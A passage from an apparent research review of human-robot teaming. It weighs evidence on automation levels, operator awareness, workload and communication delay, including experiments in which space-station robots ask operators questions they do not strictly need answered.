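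Research on driving supports this explanation. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who take up other tasks are less aware under automation than when they drive manually. A highly automated car lets its driver attend to something else, but adaptive cruise control only manages speed and distance, so the driver still has to watch the road. Automation may not free much attention, however. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found about the same workload in partly automated driving as in manual driving.

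An operator who turns to a cargo schedule while a robot inspects air vents is like the distracted driver, so the experiments that found a loss of awareness apply better here. If the operator were supervising six robots through an emergency, the box experiment would be more relevant, and giving work back to the operator would probably make things worse.

### A robot in a caregiver's hands

Which level is better might also depend on the difficulty of the task. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021) had 20 people visit a mock apartment through a wheeled robot with a screen and camera. In the less autonomous mode, participants steered with a mouse while the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the more autonomous mode, they clicked on a map and the robot planned and drove the route. The simple task was to find the resident,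 played by a humanoid robot, exchange greetings and drive back. In the complex task, participants also had to check the front door, the kitchen tap, a charger and the floor, where two objects posed a risk of falls.

Olatunji and colleagues concluded that the more autonomous mode improved performance in the simple task and the less autonomous mode improved it in the complex one. Participants' ratings of their own performance support this. For the simple task, the ratings were 4.32 out of 5 with the autonomous mode and 3.74 with steering. For the complex task, they were 4.16 and 4.50. Completion counts slightly favored the opposite mode in each task. In the simple task, 17 of the 20 participants completed everything with the autonomous mode and 19 with steering, while in the complex task 11 did so with the autonomous mode and 10 with steering.

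The awareness results have the same weakness, because they came from three self-ratings. Only the rating of how many aspects of the interaction people attended to showed a significant effect of the combination of mode and task. This rating favoured steering in the simple task and autonomy in the complex one, the opposite of rated performance. A more direct test was whether people noticed an object on the floor in the robot's path during the complex task. About as many noticed it with the autonomous mode (nine) as with steering (eight).

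The two modes also overlapped, because participants in the autonomous condition could take over the steering whenever they liked. Of the 20 participants, 12 did so, mostly in the complex task. Some took over because the robot was stuck, while others lowered its autonomy to find out what it was doing. The experiment doesn't show whether taking over helped them understand the robot, but it suggests that people take manual control when they feel they have lost track.

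### Eighteen experiments together

The results vary so much that a single experiment can support almost any position. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They wanted to test what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that more automation should help while it works and do more harm when it fails.

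Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes. The team therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment, counting two as tied unless they differed significantly, and calculated a rank correlation. The correlation runs from −1, if awareness drops with every step up in automation, to +1, if it rises with every step. The average correlation with automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

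The average correlation between automation level and awareness was −0.29. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The average was only just statistically significant, on a test that looked only for a fall. The correlations for four of the experiments show how widely the results varied.

| Experiment | Simulated task | Automation and awareness | Automation and workload |
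|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Navigation with an expert system | −0.84 | 0 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | Telerobot handling nuclear material | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | Robotic arm | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Endsley and Kaber | Boxes moving across a screen | +0.60 | +0.80 |

The robotic arm experiment, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, included both routine and abnormal situations. Of all the experiments, it had the largest benefit for routine performance, the largest fall in workload and the largest loss of awareness. Both experiments with simulated robots found the trade-off, which is some reason to expect it with real robots.

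These correlations are coarse because a tiny but significant difference counts as much as a huge one, and a large difference in a small sample may count as a tie. At least one entry is also puzzling, since the meta-analysis lists workload as rising with automation in the box experiment, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer made the selection.

The meta-analysis also suggests, more specifically, that the harm grows when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. Among the experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. If this is right, operators should keep some part in the decisions, and it matters less who gathers the data. That would favour robots that ask their operators to choose. But only two of the six experiments in this group measured performance after a failure, and the box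 experiment found better understanding when the automation chose actions.

### The dispute over control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results apply to experts doing complicated jobs. They had already questioned, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whether the available data could support design decisions for complex workplaces. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

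Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was in a plant valve, while the automation, a computerised procedure system that guided crews through their work, never failed. Working automation may well help people deal with a broken valve, and the more it does, the more it may help. The awareness questions were also about how important various readings were in a given situation, and an expert can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did get worse with more automation, and with eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the experiment could have missed real differences in performance.

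The objection to the awareness measure is strong. If the questions mostly tested professional knowledge, the higher scores are weak evidence that crews knew the current state of the plant. The objection about the valve is a fair defence of the lumberjack effect, which is a prediction about failed automation, but it matters less for space robots. When a vent is blocked on an empty station, the fault is in the air system, and the robot still works. Jamieson and Skraaning tested that kind of fault and found no sign that more automation made experts worse at handling it.

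The procedure system, however, kept helping after the valve failed, while a robot that meets an obstruction it cannot clear passes the problem to a person. No experiment in this dispute combined expert operators, a sound measure of awareness and automation that stops partway through a task. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

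### Ten minutes of manual control

Most of these experiments compared people who worked at different levels of autonomy, so they did not test whether changing the level restores lost awareness. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) is the closest laboratory precedent for such a test.

Participants used a flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated engine system that sometimes failed. For the first 40 minutes of automation, everyone was poor at noticing its failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people whose monitoring had been below a set standard took it over. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated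 throughout.

After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had switched to it detected significantly more failures, even though the task was automated again. The experiment lasted only about 40 minutes more, so it did not test whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

This design comes close to a test of restoration, since performance was poor before the change and better afterwards. But Parasuraman and colleagues measured how well operators detected failures, which is narrower than awareness, because someone can spot an abnormal gauge without understanding its cause. The comparison groups also had no other kind of interruption, such as a reminder to check the engines or ten minutes of practice at recognising faults, either of which might have produced part of the gain. The manual period was also planned, whereas an operator who takes over during an emergency has to learn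 the situation while dealing with it.

A newer synthesis found an effect in the same direction but estimated it less precisely. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as circumstances change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation modestly improved a group of safety measures, including awareness and recovery from failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Workload improved more, by about 0.50 standard deviations.

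The average combines systems that take work away from busy people with systems that give it back to idle ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of lowering autonomy. Johnson also merged awareness with other measures of safety. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload have exactly the same width, which is unlikely for outcomes from different sets of measurements, so the figures are best read as approximate. Johnson searched only for papers from 2000 onward, so the 35 do not include the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, and the two pieces of evidence are separate.

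### From the laboratory to a delayed link

A steady delay hardly changes the task of monitoring. Someone on Earth who watches carbon dioxide readings from a station at Mars sees the same curve as someone on board, at most about 22 minutes later. Boredom and misplaced confidence should affect both in much the same way, so the laboratory evidence on how passive monitoring erodes attention probably applies to slow links without much adjustment.

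The evidence on recovery applies less well to slow links, because it often comes from tasks in which operators took over by hand. In the box experiment, students had one minute of manual control after each failure. In that minute, an operator on a lunar link with a 14-second round trip would see the effects of at most four successive commands, and an operator on a Mars link would see none. A distant operator mainly needs to diagnose the fault and send a good next instruction. The decision times that Endsley and Kiris measured are a closer guide to that ability than the number of boxes a student eliminated.

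Slow links also push designers towards letting operators queue commands, which saved an estimated three hours in the Arizona driving test. But in the box experiment, students who queued their choices were among the slowest to recover when the automation failed. An operator who plans several steps ahead may have outdated information about the current step, and a slow link makes that information even older. No one in these experiments had to cope with both problems.

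The experiments also do not show whether lower autonomy improves prediction over a delay. The box experiment found no significant differences in level 3 awareness, and its students predicted the movements of boxes they could see at that moment, while an operator on a slow link has to predict from an old picture.

Parasuraman and colleagues' approach might work better under a delay than a return to joystick control would. Ten minutes of steering over a 14-second link allow about 42 round trips, which would take 31 hours with Mars at its farthest. But their participants mainly took back the job of watching for faults, which an operator on Earth could do with delayed readings. For example, the operator could take over spotting unusual changes in a station's air for ten minutes of each shift. The robot could keep its own alarms running in case the operator missed something or a warning would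 arrive too late. Parasuraman and colleagues gave their participants no such backup, though, and people who know that the machine is still checking might watch less carefully.

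## Experiments with robots that ask questions they do not need answered

Answering a question takes seconds, so it interrupts an operator's other work much less than ten minutes of manual control. In two online experiments with 582 people in total, Roy and colleagues tested whether a robot that asks occasional questions can keep its operator aware of the situation. The results differed sharply between the experiment in which the robot was reliable and the one in which it was usually wrong.

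### Moving cargo during a memory task

The participants, Americans who signed up through the crowdwork site Prolific, spent eight minutes helping an Astrobee robot store cargo on a simulated International Space Station. They watched the robot in a video window that seemed to show a live stream, which Roy and colleagues had assembled from prerecorded clips. Every 80 seconds the robot came to a blocked berth, and the cargo had to go somewhere else.

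The robot dealt with this by silent action, a confirmation question or a selection question, and each participant experienced only one of the three.

The experimenters gave participants a memory task, called an *n*-back, in a separate window to keep them from simply watching the video. Numbers appeared one at a time, and participants had to type the number from *n* places earlier. After the sequence 4, 7, 2, the right entry was 2 in the easy version, 7 in the medium version and 4 in the hard one. The task stood in for an operator's other duties, such as the cargo schedule.

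Combining three robot behaviours with three memory tasks makes nine groups, with about 29 people in each for the reliable robot and about 35 for the faulty one. To test their awareness, participants were asked every 100 seconds which of the three berths was blocked. Only four of these probes fit into eight minutes, so one person's score is very rough and the comparison depends on group averages.

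### A robot that was always right

With the reliable robot, questions clearly helped. Someone who knew nothing would still have picked the right berth a third of the time, so the size of the gain is easier to judge after correcting for guessing. If people gave the right answer whenever they knew it and otherwise guessed evenly among the three berths, a score of *s* means that they knew the answer in (3*s* − 1)/2 of cases.

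| Robot's behaviour | Share of probes answered correctly | Estimated share known without guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection question | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Confirmation question | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Silent action | 0.44 | 0.16 |

People with a silent robot therefore knew which berth was blocked about one time in six, and people who got questions knew about two times in five. This is a larger improvement than the raw scores show, but people who had just dealt with a question about a blocked berth still usually didn't know which berth it was.

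The Bayes factor was about 12,000 for selection questions compared with silence and about 770 for confirmation questions, which is very strong evidence of a difference in both cases. Roy and colleagues conclude that the benefit held whether the memory task was easy or hard. They do not report separate awareness scores for each memory task in this experiment, so the claim about task difficulty is harder to check.

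Workload ratings did not rise when the robot asked questions. The Bayes factors were evidence against both an overall effect of the robot's behaviour (0.04) and an increase in workload from questions under only some versions of the memory task (0.06). The scale was sensitive enough to register the difficulty of the memory task, since average ratings rose from 2.62 out of 5 with the easy version to 3.42 with the medium one and 3.88 with the hard one.

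But the robot's questions most likely drew people's attention away from the memory task. Roy and colleagues do not report how well people did on it. If people made more memory errors whenever the robot asked something, the questions did harm that the ratings did not capture. For the operator with the cargo schedule, that harm would be mistakes in the schedule.

An earlier experiment did show a drawback of this kind. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, paired people with a simulated robot for a task modelled on soldiers sealing off and searching an area. In some conditions the robot only gave information, and in others it also asked for it. People found the robot that asked more likeable and more intelligent, but they missed more of the targets they were supposed to classify. Lakhmani also measured awareness, but the abstract, which lists the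 main findings, mentions no gain in it from the questions.

### A robot that was usually wrong

Roy and colleagues expected questions to be even more useful with a robot that makes mistakes, because an aware operator could catch them. They repeated the cargo task with 318 people and a robot that sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked. The robot chose the wrong place for the cargo in at least three out of five cases, although they describe its decisions as occasionally faulty.

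| Measure | Selection question | Confirmation question | Silent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, easy memory task | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Awareness, hard memory task | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Correct answers to the robot, easy memory task | 84.6% | 55.9% | – |
| Correct answers, medium memory task | 71% | 61.1% | – |
| Correct answers, hard memory task | 78% | 57% | – |
| Correct answers, all participants | 77.9% | 53.7% | – |
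| Average response time | 8.7 seconds | 15.9 seconds | – |

The general benefit for awareness disappeared. Across all the memory tasks, the Bayes factor for an effect of the robot's behaviour was 0.09, which is evidence against an effect. Selection questions led to better awareness than silence only when the memory task was hard, with a Bayes factor of about 5, compared with 12,000 for the reliable robot. With the medium memory task, the evidence was against any difference between the three behaviours.

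The scores for the easy and hard tasks fit the theory in one respect. People with a silent robot did well with the easy task but little better than guessing with the hard one, while people who got selection questions did about equally well with both. The questions seem to have made up for the attention that the memory task took away. If so, they should have produced a smaller benefit with the medium task, but they produced none. With about 35 people per group, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so some of the pattern may be noise.

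The answers people gave are more encouraging than their awareness scores. Roy and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it led the robot to take the best action. They could not score the silent robot this way because it asked no questions, but it erred in at least three out of five decisions, so it got at most 40% right. Selection questions raised this to about 78%, and even confirmation questions raised it to about 54%.

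The questions appear to have improved decisions even when they did not improve awareness. With the easy memory task, people who got selection questions were no more aware than people with a silent robot, yet they answered correctly 85% of the time. Decisions improved because the robot obeyed the answers, and the person usually decided better than the robot would have.

Roy and colleagues state in their abstract that selection questions improved task performance regardless of workload. Their results support this for the easy and hard memory tasks, but the Bayes factor for the medium task was 0.92, which is inconclusive. They also report a Bayes factor of 0.07 for whether the advantage depended on the memory task, and call this "anecdotal" evidence against such a dependence. By the usual convention, 0.07 is strong evidence against it, so either the number or the label is probably a misprint.

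### Why confirmation questions did harm

When the memory task was easy, people who got confirmation questions from the robot scored 0.34 on the awareness probe, almost exactly what guessing would give, and they would have known more without the questions.

Roy and colleagues think the extra step is the main reason. The reliable robot always proposed the best option, so people rarely had reason to reject it. The faulty robot often proposed a bad one, which people had to reject before answering a follow-up question. If they rejected three proposals out of five and each follow-up took as long as an ordinary selection question, the follow-ups would add about 5 seconds to the average exchange. That would account for most of the 7-second difference in response time, if the recorded times include the follow-up.

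The rest of the difference may come from people thinking harder. They had to compare the robot's choice with their own, and they may also have wondered whether the robot had made a mistake, whether it was to blame and how to correct it. Roy and colleagues take this idea from a psychological model of how people assign blame. A list of options doesn't prompt these questions because it contains no proposal to criticize.

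The harm appeared only with the easy memory task, most likely because people doing the hard one had almost no awareness to lose. With the hard task, people scored 0.38, close to guessing, whether the robot asked confirmation questions or stayed silent. Confirmation questions also left people close to guessing with the easy task. The questions were probably about equally unhelpful with both tasks, but people doing the easy one could find out more without them.

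Roy and colleagues' explanations treat the question as a distraction, but it may also have misled people, a possibility they don't discuss. The robot was sometimes wrong about which berth was blocked, and a proposal based on that error would suggest something false about the berths. When the probe then asked which berth was blocked, anyone who had trusted the robot would get it wrong, however carefully they had thought about the proposal. A selection question implies less about the berths, so it would mislead people less often.

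The two causes call for different remedies. If the additional step is the cause, combining the "no" and the alternative in one reply, as on a slow link, should help. If people believed a mistaken robot, showing the camera image beside the question would help more, because they could check the berth themselves. Comparing people's wrong answers with the robot's errors would help distinguish the causes, and Roy and colleagues have published their data.

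The researchers conclude that performative autonomy suits robots whose confidence in their decisions is justified. For other robots, they expect it to work only when the operator has a lot of other work. This is hard to use as a design rule, because a robot with a faulty sensor does not detect that its confidence is unjustified, and its designers may not know either. Designers who are unsure would do best with selection questions. These did at least as well as confirmation questions in every comparison of awareness, took less time to answer, and never left people clearly less aware than a silent robot did.

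### Questions compared with silence

Because the experiment compared the questions with silence, the gain may have come from learning of the blockage rather than from deciding what to do about it. This is more likely because the robot and the numbers were in separate windows, so participants with a silent robot had to be looking at the right window at the right time to notice the blockage. A beep, or a message that said "Berth 2 is blocked, so I am using berth 3", might have alerted them as well as a question did.

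Other experiments give some idea of what a plain message might have done. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people worked with a virtual robot to search for and rescue victims. The robot either stayed silent, said what it was doing, said what it was doing and why, or adjusted its messages according to their relevance and the time pressure. Each person did one task in which the work was split and one in which they and the robot depended heavily on each other, for instance because the robot could not carry badly injured adults by itself.

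Only the robot that explained itself left people more aware than the silent one, and only in the task where the person and robot depended on each other. This supports Roy and colleagues' doubts about status updates, since people were no more aware when the robot stated what it was doing than when it was silent. It also weakens the case for questions, because explanations raised awareness without requiring a response. However, with about 18 people per style, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from plain statements.

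Mutual dependence between the person and the robot also made people more aware in general, which is close to what the theory of lowered autonomy predicts, but it raised workload and worsened team performance. Verhagen and colleagues changed how much of the work the person had to share with the robot throughout the task. An occasional question is a far smaller change, so its effects on workload and performance may be much smaller too.

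Sousa Silva and colleagues found that questions brought no gain over announcements in a different task. They point out that their participants had all the information in view, while those in the cargo task had to switch windows. If this explains the different results, the questions in the cargo task may have helped mainly by prompting participants to switch windows, which an announcement could also have done.

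### The overlap between probe and question

The awareness probe was about the same fact that prompted the robot's question. Someone who has just decided where to put cargo because berth 2 is blocked has a good chance of remembering berth 2. If the robot offered the two free berths as options, anyone who remembered them could work out the blocked one by elimination, without having looked at the video.

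The equivalent on an empty station would be to ask the operator what to do about a blocked vent and then test whether they remember which vent it was. An operator could pass without knowing whether carbon dioxide was rising or what the robot had already tried.

The gain is still useful. The blocked berth was the only thing in the task that needed a decision, and most people with a silent robot missed it. Reliably noticing such events helps an operator even if they understand nothing more about the situation.

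The experimenters could have tested how far the benefit extends by adding probes about things the robot had not mentioned, such as where it was heading or how much cargo was left. If the robot's question makes people look around and think about the robot's situation, they should do better on these probes too, but if they only learn a fact from it, they should do better only on probes about the blocked berth.

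### Eight minutes without a lapse

A new blocked berth appeared every 80 seconds, so every probe after the first blocked berth came within 80 seconds of the most recent one. The experiments therefore show that the benefit lasts for about a minute after a question, but they did not test whether it lasts longer. A robot asking at the same rate would have to ask more than a thousand questions a day.

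The experiments also tested whether questions maintain awareness, not whether they restore it, because the robot behaved the same way throughout. The group with the hard memory task and a silent, faulty robot came closest to a lapse in awareness. After correction for guessing, they knew which berth was blocked only about 7% of the time. People with the same memory task who got selection questions knew it about a third of the time.

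Each of those questions arguably restored a little awareness, since it drew a participant's attention from the numbers back to the robot. But participants had missed at most a few events in a simple task they had learned minutes earlier, whereas the operator who turns from the cargo schedule to a blocked vent has missed two hours of events.

Roy and colleagues added no communication delay either, so the results leave open whether the gain would be worth a longer wait.

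### A larger experiment without an effect

Roy and Williams (2024) tested performative autonomy again with 404 people, more than in either cargo experiment. Participants played a resource management game in which the robot periodically contacted its human teammate in ways meant to raise awareness. The experiment did not demonstrate an effect, and Roy and Williams attributed this to the game itself.

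That could be right, because a real benefit can go undetected in a game so easy to follow that everyone stays aware whatever the robot does. This seems to have happened in the resource game that Sousa Silva and colleagues used a year later, where people answered nearly 90% of probes correctly in every condition. The summary of the experiment by Roy and Williams also gives no Bayes factor, so the result may be merely inconclusive.

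Still, this explanation was offered after the fact, and if the choice of task can make the effect disappear, it may also have produced the effect in the cargo experiment. People in that experiment had to look away from the robot to do the memory task, and a silent robot gave them no reason to look back. An operator who is busy with a cargo schedule on another screen is in much the same position, but one who has the robot's camera and status on the same screen as everything else may gain nothing from the questions.

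Researchers could easily test why the questions helped by putting the video and the numbers in one window. The questions should then help much less if they worked by making people switch windows, but the layout should matter little if they worked by making people think about the decision.

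## Experiments that add a communication delay

In the cargo experiments, the robot could go back to work as soon as the person answered its question. In 2023, Sousa Silva and colleagues were the first to test performative autonomy over a simulated slow link. They measured how long the work took and what people thought of the robot, but not awareness. Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated the task and added awareness probes. Questions slowed the work, more so with a delay, and left people no more aware than announcements did.

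### A game with a remote robot

Both experiments used a computer game in which the player clears stations on a ten-by-ten grid using resources of four colours. In the 2025 version, each of the 20 stations required either 60 units of one colour or 30 units each of two colours. A Misty II, a small programmable robot in another room, collected whichever colour it was facing. Players watched the robot on a separate monitor, and a panel in the game showed roughly how much they had of each colour.

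Every 50 seconds, the robot calculated which colour the player would need most. If it was not already collecting that colour, it sent a message as text and speech. Depending on the game, it asked the player to choose among three colours, asked them to accept or reject one colour, or announced the colour it would collect next. Players could not redirect it at any other time.

The robot would always have made the best choice without asking, so a player's answer could at best match it. Asking therefore still had its drawbacks in this game but lacked the benefit it had in the second cargo experiment, where people's answers corrected a faulty robot.

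Each person played three games, with a different delay and a different kind of message each time. The researchers divided participants into three groups and paired the delays with the messages differently for each group. This balances the overall comparisons between delays and between messages. But only one group played each of the nine pairings, always at the same point in the session. Comparing questions with announcements at the longest delay, for example, means comparing different people, some of whom had had more practice.

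### The time lost to questions

The 2023 experiment used nominal delays of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, and each delay occurred up to three times whenever the robot switched colours. Sousa Silva and colleagues discarded 13 sessions because of network problems, leaving results from 60 students and staff at a small engineering university.

| Nominal delay | Selection questions | Confirmation questions | Announcements | Extra time for selection questions over announcements |
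|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 434 seconds | 395 seconds | 376 seconds | 15% |
| 5 seconds | 556 seconds | 534 seconds | 430 seconds | 29% |
| 10 seconds | 651 seconds | 589 seconds | 495 seconds | 32% |

Selection questions lengthened the game by about a minute when there was no delay and by more than two and a half minutes at the longest delay. The Bayes factor was about 690,000 in favor of delay changing how much time the questions added. Practice may have affected the individual averages, but the formula for time spent waiting also predicts that the questions add more time as the delay grows.

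The amounts are plausible too. If players took 8.7 seconds to answer a selection question, as people did in the second cargo experiment, the 58 seconds lost when there was no delay would equal about seven questions. That is close to the most that could fit into a seven-minute game in which a message could come every 50 seconds. With the same number of questions at the longest delay, each would have taken about 22 seconds, including 13 or 14 due to the link. The longer game may have contained more questions, in which case each would have taken less time.

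It is less clear which pauses widened the gap. *Worth the Wait* describes three pauses for every switch, whichever kind of message the robot sent. The delay would then have affected announcements as much as questions, and the gap should have stayed about the same unless players answered more slowly. *Toward RAPS*, which used the same game, describes an additional delay only when the player replied, which fits the widening gap better.

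At the longest delay, confirmation questions were about a minute quicker than selection questions. With the faulty cargo robot, confirmation questions had taken nearly twice as long to answer. The results probably differ because the robot here was always right, so players had little reason to reject its proposals. A designer who wants to save time on a slow link therefore needs to know how often the robot's proposals are good.

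The 32% figure applies only to a robot that asks a question almost every minute. At 22 seconds per question, a robot that asked once an hour would lose less than 1% of its working time. Sousa Silva and colleagues reasonably conclude that performative autonomy may be a poor choice when time is short, but a designer can also limit the loss by having the robot ask less often.

### A better teammate, but slower

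Participants liked the robot better when it asked questions than when it made announcements. After each game, they rated from 1 to 5 whether it was a good teammate and whether they would choose it again. Without a delay, the average rating was 4.1 with selection questions, about 4.1 with confirmation questions, and 3.9 with announcements. At the longest delay, the averages were 3.8, about 3.1, and 2.3, respectively.

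Sousa Silva and colleagues describe this as resilience to delay. They suspect that an announcement takes control away from the player, who feels the loss more when the robot is also slow to act. The evidence that people preferred a robot that asked questions at the longest delay is strong, with a Bayes factor of 110 for selection questions over announcements. The averages are consistent with resilience, but the evidence that delay increased the preference is inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.902.

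A good rating is also a weak reason to adopt a slower way of working, because the players had no deadline and lost nothing but time. An operator dealing with a blocked vent and rising carbon dioxide might like being consulted less. Still, an operator who dislikes a robot may stop paying attention to its messages, so the ratings might matter more on a long mission than in a ten-minute game.

The 2023 experiment found no sign that questions increased workload. Participants rated every item on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire except physical demand. The Bayes factors were 0.064 for an effect of delay, 0.103 for the kind of message and 0.120 for a combined effect, all evidence against an effect. This result agrees with the cargo experiments but not with the next experiment.

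### Awareness with a delay

For the 2025 experiment, Sousa Silva and colleagues recruited 115 people at the Colorado School of Mines and analysed the results of 76. They give the delays as 0, 15 and 30 seconds, where 15 seconds represents the round trip to the Moon and 30 seconds a mission slightly beyond it. These were probably the same delays as in the 2023 experiment, counted differently. *Toward RAPS* reports an experiment in the same game with 76 participants and exactly the same average ratings of the robot's autonomy, but it gives the delays as 0, 5 and 10 seconds. Three pauses of 5 or 10 seconds add up to 15 or 30 seconds.

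From time to time, the game hid the panel and asked the player which resource they had most of. Sousa Silva and colleagues modelled this question on the SAGAT questions about understanding. The table below gives the average scores for awareness, workload (on a scale from 0 to 100) and trust.

| Measure and stated delay | Selection questions | Confirmation questions | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
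| Awareness, no delay | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.883 |
| Awareness, 15 seconds | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.853 |
| Awareness, 30 seconds | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.880 |
| Workload, no delay | 42.3 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
| Workload, 15 seconds | 46.7 | 46.4 | 41.3 |
| Workload, 30 seconds | 50.2 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust, no delay | 5.21 | 5.83 | 4.88 |
| Trust, 15 seconds | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.32 |
| Trust, 30 seconds | 5.09 | 4.65 | 4.92 |

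Awareness was close to 0.88 at every delay and for every kind of message. The Bayes factors, 0.046 for delay and 0.082 for the kind of message, are clear evidence that neither affected awareness.

It is unclear whether the effect of the questions depends on the delay, since the Bayes factor for this was 0.354, which is narrowly inconclusive. As the delay grew, scores with selection questions fell from 0.898 to 0.845, while scores with confirmation questions rose. If the decline is real, selection questions do worst at long delays, when operators most need help. But each average comes from about 25 people, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores at the longest delay is only about twice its standard error. Practice could also explain part of the gap.

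A larger sample would probably not have changed the main result. The overall average for each kind of message has a standard error of about 0.01, so the experiment would very likely have detected a difference of five percentage points. The doubts are about what the probe measured and whether players had any awareness to gain.

### Workload rose when a delayed robot asked

In the 2025 experiment, unlike the earlier ones, questions increased workload. Average workload was 46.4 with selection questions, 45.0 with confirmation questions and 40.9 with announcements, and the Bayes factor for an effect of message type was 5.32. The increase came entirely from the games with a delay. At the longest delay, workload was about 13 points higher with either type of question than with announcements, but without a delay, it was highest with announcements. The Bayes factor for this combined effect of message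 type and delay was 4.14, which is moderate evidence. The evidence is weakened by the fact that different people played each combination.

Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest that dealing with prompts on top of a delay overwhelmed players, while a slow robot that only made announcements gave them more time for the rest of the game. Scarcity may also have contributed, because a delayed robot spends more time idle and delivers less, so players have smaller stocks and a choice of colour matters more.

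Sousa Silva and colleagues offer two reasons why earlier experiments missed this drawback. One is that the cargo robot spoke only every 100 seconds, half as often as their own robot, which had a 50-second cycle. But according to Roy and colleagues, 100 seconds was the interval between awareness probes, and their robot reached a blocked berth every 80 seconds. The difference in frequency was therefore smaller than Sousa Silva and colleagues assume. It also can't explain the conflict with the 2023 experiment, where the robot had the same 50-second cycle.

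The other reason is that the 2023 analysis ignored the weights that participants can give to NASA-TLX items, which could matter if questions mainly increased the kinds of demand that people considered most important. Another possible reason is that only the 2025 experiment used awareness probes, which interrupted players to test their memory. Remembering four totals while answering a robot may be harder than doing either alone.

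The conflict between the two experiments remains unresolved. Multiplying their Bayes factors for the kind of message, 0.103 and 5.32, gives about 0.55, which is inconclusive, though this is a crude way to combine them. A designer should not assume that questions take no mental effort, particularly on a slow link where they come often.

### People held the delay against the robot

Before each game, the researchers reminded participants that any delay came from the robot's remote location and was not its fault. Average trust still fell from 5.31 without a delay to 4.89 at the longest delay (Bayes factor 4.69), and ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from 3.70 to 3.41 (Bayes factor about 20). Sousa Silva and colleagues think people may have judged the slower robot to be less reliable, or expected it to find a way around the delay.

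The robot's questions did not lower trust or perceived intelligence overall. However, *Toward RAPS* reports that participants considered a questioning robot less able to plan, carry out its own actions and operate without outside control. They considered it no less able to sense its surroundings.

After the 2023 experiment, the team had wondered whether asking questions would keep delay from lowering trust in the robot, as it seemed to do for the teammate ratings. The results give this little support. Trust in the announcing robot was about the same at the longest delay as without one, so there was no loss of trust for questions to prevent. Trust fell most in the robot that asked for confirmation, from 5.83 to 4.65. Neither pattern is reliable, because the evidence on whether the kind of message changed the effect of delay was inconclusive (0.776). For now, the evidence that questions make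 a slow robot more acceptable comes from the teammate ratings.

### Why the questions did not raise awareness

The delay is unlikely to explain the missing gain from questions, and the game is a more likely reason. Questions brought no clear gain even in the games without a delay, where people scored 0.898 with selection questions and 0.883 with announcements. Roy and Williams (2024) also failed to demonstrate a benefit in a resource management game, and their summary mentions no delay.

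Zhu introduced the original version of the game in a thesis on whether a robot's unprompted explanations increase trust. The game suited that purpose, but it gives players little opportunity to lose track, because they need resources to clear stations and so have to check their totals to make progress. In the cargo experiments, by contrast, people could do the memory task well without knowing which berth was blocked.

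This supports Sousa Silva and colleagues' most convincing explanation, that players already had everything in view. A question can do little to redirect a player's attention to a panel they are already reading.

It also explains why scores were so close to the maximum. In the first cargo experiment, selection questions raised awareness by 0.18, but a player who starts at 0.88 can gain at most 0.12. The Bayes factor of 0.082 is good evidence that the questions added nothing in this game, but it is weak evidence about tasks in which people do lose track.

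The exclusions may have raised the scores further. The researchers left out the 31 of 115 participants who failed attention checks, which is normal practice and protects the questionnaires from careless answers. But if these participants were also less attentive during the game, the analysis lost some of the people whom a robot's questions might have helped most.

More frequent messages are a weaker explanation. Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest that a message every 50 seconds keeps operator awareness high, whatever kind of message it is. This is possible, but the experiment did not vary how often the robot sent messages, and the cargo robot didn't send them much less often. The panel alone could have produced the same scores.

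The comparison had also changed from the cargo experiments, where the alternative to a question was silence. Here it was an announcement that named the old colour and the new one. The two results would be consistent if questions help mainly by alerting people to a change, which announcements also do. That would favour announcements on a slow link. At the longest delay in 2023, games with announcements took 24% less time than games with selection questions.

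This reading fits the evidence, but neither experiment tests it. A test would need to compare silent, announcing and questioning robots in one task that people can lose track of. Sousa Silva and colleagues conclude that robots can "boost overall human Situational Awareness" by sending frequent status updates, but their design can't support this. Every robot sent messages, so there are no scores from players without messages to compare with the scores of 0.88.

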